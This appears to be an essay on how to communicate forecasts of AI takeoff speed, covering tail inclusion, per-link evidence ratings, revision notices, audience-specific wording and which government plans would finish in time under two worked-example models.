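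A takeoff forecast should include both the fast and slow tails, even if leaving out the fast one would make it seem more moderate. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, and AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. These forecasts were about what AI could do, not about takeoff, so they are weak evidence about which tail deserves more weight. They are better evidence for including both, because forecasters erred in both directions.

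### Rating the evidence separately

Under the IPCC's rules, a finding with limited evidence and low agreement gets no likelihood phrase, so a forecaster who followed them strictly would delete the 60%. Officials would then have to come up with their own number, probably with less thought. It would be better to keep the 60%, label it as the forecaster's opinion and rate the evidence separately.

There is some evidence that readers can use both a forecast's range and the forecaster's confidence in it. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (2021), Padilla, Powell and colleagues asked people to make simulated decisions about sending aid to alpaca farmers in Peru, based on forecasts of freezing nights. People saw the distribution of possible temperatures and, in some conditions, how confident the forecaster was. They were more cautious when the distribution was wider, and also when the forecaster was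 less confident. The researchers recommend giving both.

The extra caution could be a mistake, though. If the forecaster has already widened her distribution because the evidence is poor, a reader who widens it again counts the same doubt twice. IPCC authors may have done something similar when they read "likely" as a lower probability at medium confidence. The forecaster should add a sentence such as "These figures already allow for the weak evidence," although nobody has tested whether that works.

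A single rating for the whole forecast can also mislead, because some links in the argument have much better support than others. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence only about automating AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because they think AI companies will lack data from other fields. METR's figures give them no reason to change their minds about that. The evidence for each link might be rated as follows.

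| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already speeding up AI research | Medium: internal data from one company, partly redacted | Medium: people dispute the size of the effect |
| AI will soon be able to do all of it | Limited: extrapolation from short trends | Low |
| Superintelligence would follow quickly | Limited: models, with no past cases | Low |

The last row matters most for takeoff speed, and the news in November 2026 was mainly about the first.

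Good ratings don't guarantee a good forecast. Lifland and colleagues felt more confident in August 2026 partly because they had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. This was a proper use of a separate rating because the evidence had improved without changing the estimate much. But METR's result was still unexpected under their model.

### Saying what would change the forecast

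The last step is to name the observations that would change the estimate. In this example the two models differ over computing power, so the forecaster could write, "If research keeps accelerating while computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, we'd move towards an 83% chance of a takeoff under two years. If a shortage of computing power slows research, we'd move towards 38%." Because she gives the two models equal weight, these figures average to about 60%, her overall estimate.

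Tadepalli's article suggests real observations of this kind. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but he thinks extra computing power for experiments might explain about as much of it as AI does. A company could help settle this by publishing its spending on experiments.

He also proposes a check on the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different companies and OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with an older model rather than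 with no AI. But a forecaster could say in advance how she would respond if Anthropic's researchers gave the same answer.

This step mostly rests on judgment. Its main attraction, as with statements of resilience, is that readers can check it early.

### Rewriting two statements

Lifland and colleagues titled their November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They could have called it "We Now See a 35–65% Chance of Top-Expert AI Before 2028", which matches the forecast in their text and isn't longer than the original. The condition about a deliberate slowdown would fit in the subtitle. The new title is duller and might get fewer clicks, but people who read only the title would come away with something the authors believe.

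Confident denials need the same treatment. Bryson (2026) opened her September post, *AI will not "launch" again*, with the sentence 'AI will not "launch" in the next six months,' and went on to argue that elections, climate change and inequality were the more pressing dangers. She may turn out to be right, but readers can't tell what would count as a launch, or whether she puts the chance at 5% or 0.1%. A definition and a number would let people compare her view with Kokotajlo's.

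Strictly, Bryson makes a forecast, so this isn't dismissal. The invented example of dismissal from earlier was: "Experts can't say whether takeoff would last months or decades, so governments have no reason to prepare for it." A skeptic could write this instead:

> Experts disagree about whether takeoff would take months or decades. I think there is about a 3% chance that it would take less than a year, because I expect shortages of computing power and data to slow it down. I would support only preparations that are worth making at that probability.

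The skeptic still opposes most of the spending, but others can now dispute the 3% figure or the reason for it. She has also stated why the $1 billion preparation fails her test.

### One forecast for three audiences

A headline has room for very little, so the forecaster has to choose what to leave out. This one keeps both ends of the shared range:

> Once AI masters AI research, superintelligence could be months or eight years away

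This wording gives no probabilities, condition or rating of the evidence, and "could" is vague. But it names no year that readers might later hold against the forecaster, and unlike Croxton's headline about next year, it doesn't give only the fast end of the range.

An official needs the probabilities and the main reason for doubt. For this reader, the forecaster can round the probabilities to the nearest five percentage points, which did not measurably reduce even superforecasters' accuracy.

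> If AI becomes able to replace the best human AI researchers, and nobody deliberately slows development, superintelligence would likely follow within two years (about a 60% chance). There is about a 20% chance that it would take less than six months, and about a 15% chance that it would take more than five years. We averaged two models. One gives about an 85% chance of less than two years, and the other gives about 40% because it predicts that a shortage of computing power would slow research. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so the evidence is limited, and we have already allowed for that in our figures. We recommend deciding now who could order a slowdown, because there may be no time to settle it later.

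Mentioning the disagreement may reduce trust somewhat, but the official needs to know about it. The recommendation at the end might restore a little of that trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian study in which experts disagreed about an invented tap water contaminant. People trusted the government marginally more when it called the contaminant a potential risk and recommended precautions.

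Technical readers can have everything.

| Length of takeoff | Model A | Model B | Average, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 33% | 6% | 19% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 27% | 11% | 19% |
| 1 to 2 years | 23% | 21% | 22% |
| 2 to 5 years | 14% | 32% | 23% |
| Over 5 years | 3% | 30% | 17% |

The table's caption should include the forecast's definitions, condition and date, since people copy tables without the surrounding text. The models' probabilities are similar for one to two years and differ most for the shortest and longest durations. The average column doesn't show these differences.

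A graph could help too. Padilla and colleagues describe a "quantile dotplot", which shows a distribution as stacked dots of equal probability. With 20 dots, each stands for 5%, so a reader who counts 12 below two years can see a 60% chance that takeoff will take less than that. In several experiments, people made better decisions with such plots than with plain intervals.

### Announcing a revision

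Forecasters revise often, and readers need to know whether a change comes from new evidence about AI, a mistake in the old forecast, or a new definition or condition. Croxton's headline began with the quotation "I was seriously wrong", from which readers could learn that there had been an error but not whether the world had also changed.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its model's dates for full coding automation about three to five years later. A large part of this change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Newspapers reported a delay, which many readers would take to mean that AI had slowed down.

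*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave a clearer account of a change in April. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update printed the old and new dates together and numbered the reasons for the change. Two were new data: an improved version of METR's time-horizon measurements and results for newly tested models. A third was a shorter estimate of the doubling time for time horizons, based partly on those data. The fourth was a judgment by Kokotajlo, who was impressed by a new model and cut the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one.

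The list would be even more useful if it showed how far each reason had moved the date. A forecaster can work this out by changing one thing at a time. Suppose new evidence leads the forecaster with the two models to raise her weight on model A from 50% to 70%. That lifts the chance of a takeoff under two years from 60% to 69%. She then finds that model B counted one bottleneck twice. Fixing this raises model B's own figure from 38% to 50%, and her overall figure to 73%. Her notice could read:

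> We now put the chance of a takeoff under two years at 73%, up from 60%. New evidence accounts for 9 points of the change. The other 4 points come from correcting an error, because we had counted one bottleneck twice in our slower model. Our definitions and conditions have not changed.

The split depends on which change she made first. If she had corrected the mistake first, the correction would have accounted for about 6 points and the new evidence for about 7. She should therefore say which she did first, or describe the shares as approximate. New evidence can also expose an old error. METR's estimate gave new information about Anthropic, but it also suggested a fault in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland and colleagues discussed possible faults separately from the new forecast.

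It helps to record the reasons for changing a forecast when the change is made. When the AI Futures Project published a history of its forecasts, Lifland could only suggest likely reasons why his median for AGI had moved from about 2050 in 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and then to 2035 a few months later. Corrections should also appear where people will find the old figure. After Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, newer data pointed to 75%. They left the original figure in place and added a dated note beneath it with the new one.

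Admitting uncertainty in a forecast can help preserve trust if the forecast is later revised. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read that the vaccine was 60% effective, while others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. The two groups trusted the speaker equally. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the figure was nearer 40%. Trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had been given the single figure.

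The range protected the speaker even though 40% lay outside it. The range may not account for the whole effect, because the confident version also promised an end to restrictions, while the other only expressed hope for one.

Admitting a mistake probably does little harm. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that the public trusted researchers more when they criticised their own work and intended to do better. It also cites earlier studies in which news of scientific reforms had no effect on trust or even lowered it.

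Getting people to forget the old number is harder. *The continued influence effect and situation models* examines how information keeps affecting people's judgments after its source has withdrawn it. The effect was stronger when the original source was more credible, so a respected forecaster's old date may be harder to replace. That is a reason to name the old figure and say it no longer stands, although the study didn't test this on forecasts.

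### Plans that depend on speed

Ord warns officials against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they prefer, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also warns them against waiting until the uncertainty is gone, which probably won't happen until events are under way and only crude responses are left.

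A forecast helps officials avoid both mistakes if it shows which plans would be finished in time. The next table gives the chance that takeoff would last long enough for a government to finish each plan if it started work on the day SAR arrived. The lead times are illustrative.

| Plan | Time needed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out an emergency order drafted beforehand | 3 months | 87% | 99% |
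| Set up a new inspection body | 1 year | 40% | 83% |
| Negotiate and pass a major law | 2 years | 17% | 62% |
| Build up a new field of research | 5 years | 3% | 30% |

The first plan works in most cases under either model, so officials can adopt it without settling the argument about takeoff speed. The law's success depends heavily on which model is right, and the research field would probably be too late under both. The government could start the slower plans before SAR arrives, in which case their success would depend more on timelines than on takeoff speed.

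Some work is worth starting early however fast takeoff turns out to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave for aligned superintelligence to solve, and they separate these from challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. Protecting AI models from theft is one of the early challenges. A stolen model would be dangerous in a slow takeoff as well as a fast one, and nobody could make it secret again.

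Other choices do depend on speed. Retraining workers makes more sense if takeoff lasts a decade than if it lasts six months. A plan to watch each stage of takeoff and regulate in response works only if officials have enough time to act between stages. For these plans, the official should ask how the forecaster weighted her models, and it may be worth paying for research that would show which model is more accurate.

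Ord recommends that governments hedge by giving fast scenarios somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because governments are least prepared for those. He also defends slow projects such as books. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect and sees a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

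One commenter disagreed, arguing that most people should concentrate on short timelines because those scenarios are more dangerous and fewer people have worked on them. The commenter added that preparations for short timelines usually remain useful if AI takes longer, whereas slow projects are worth little if it arrives early. This last point is often true of takeoff as well. An emergency order drafted for a six-month takeoff would still be available in an eight-year one, though it might need amending.
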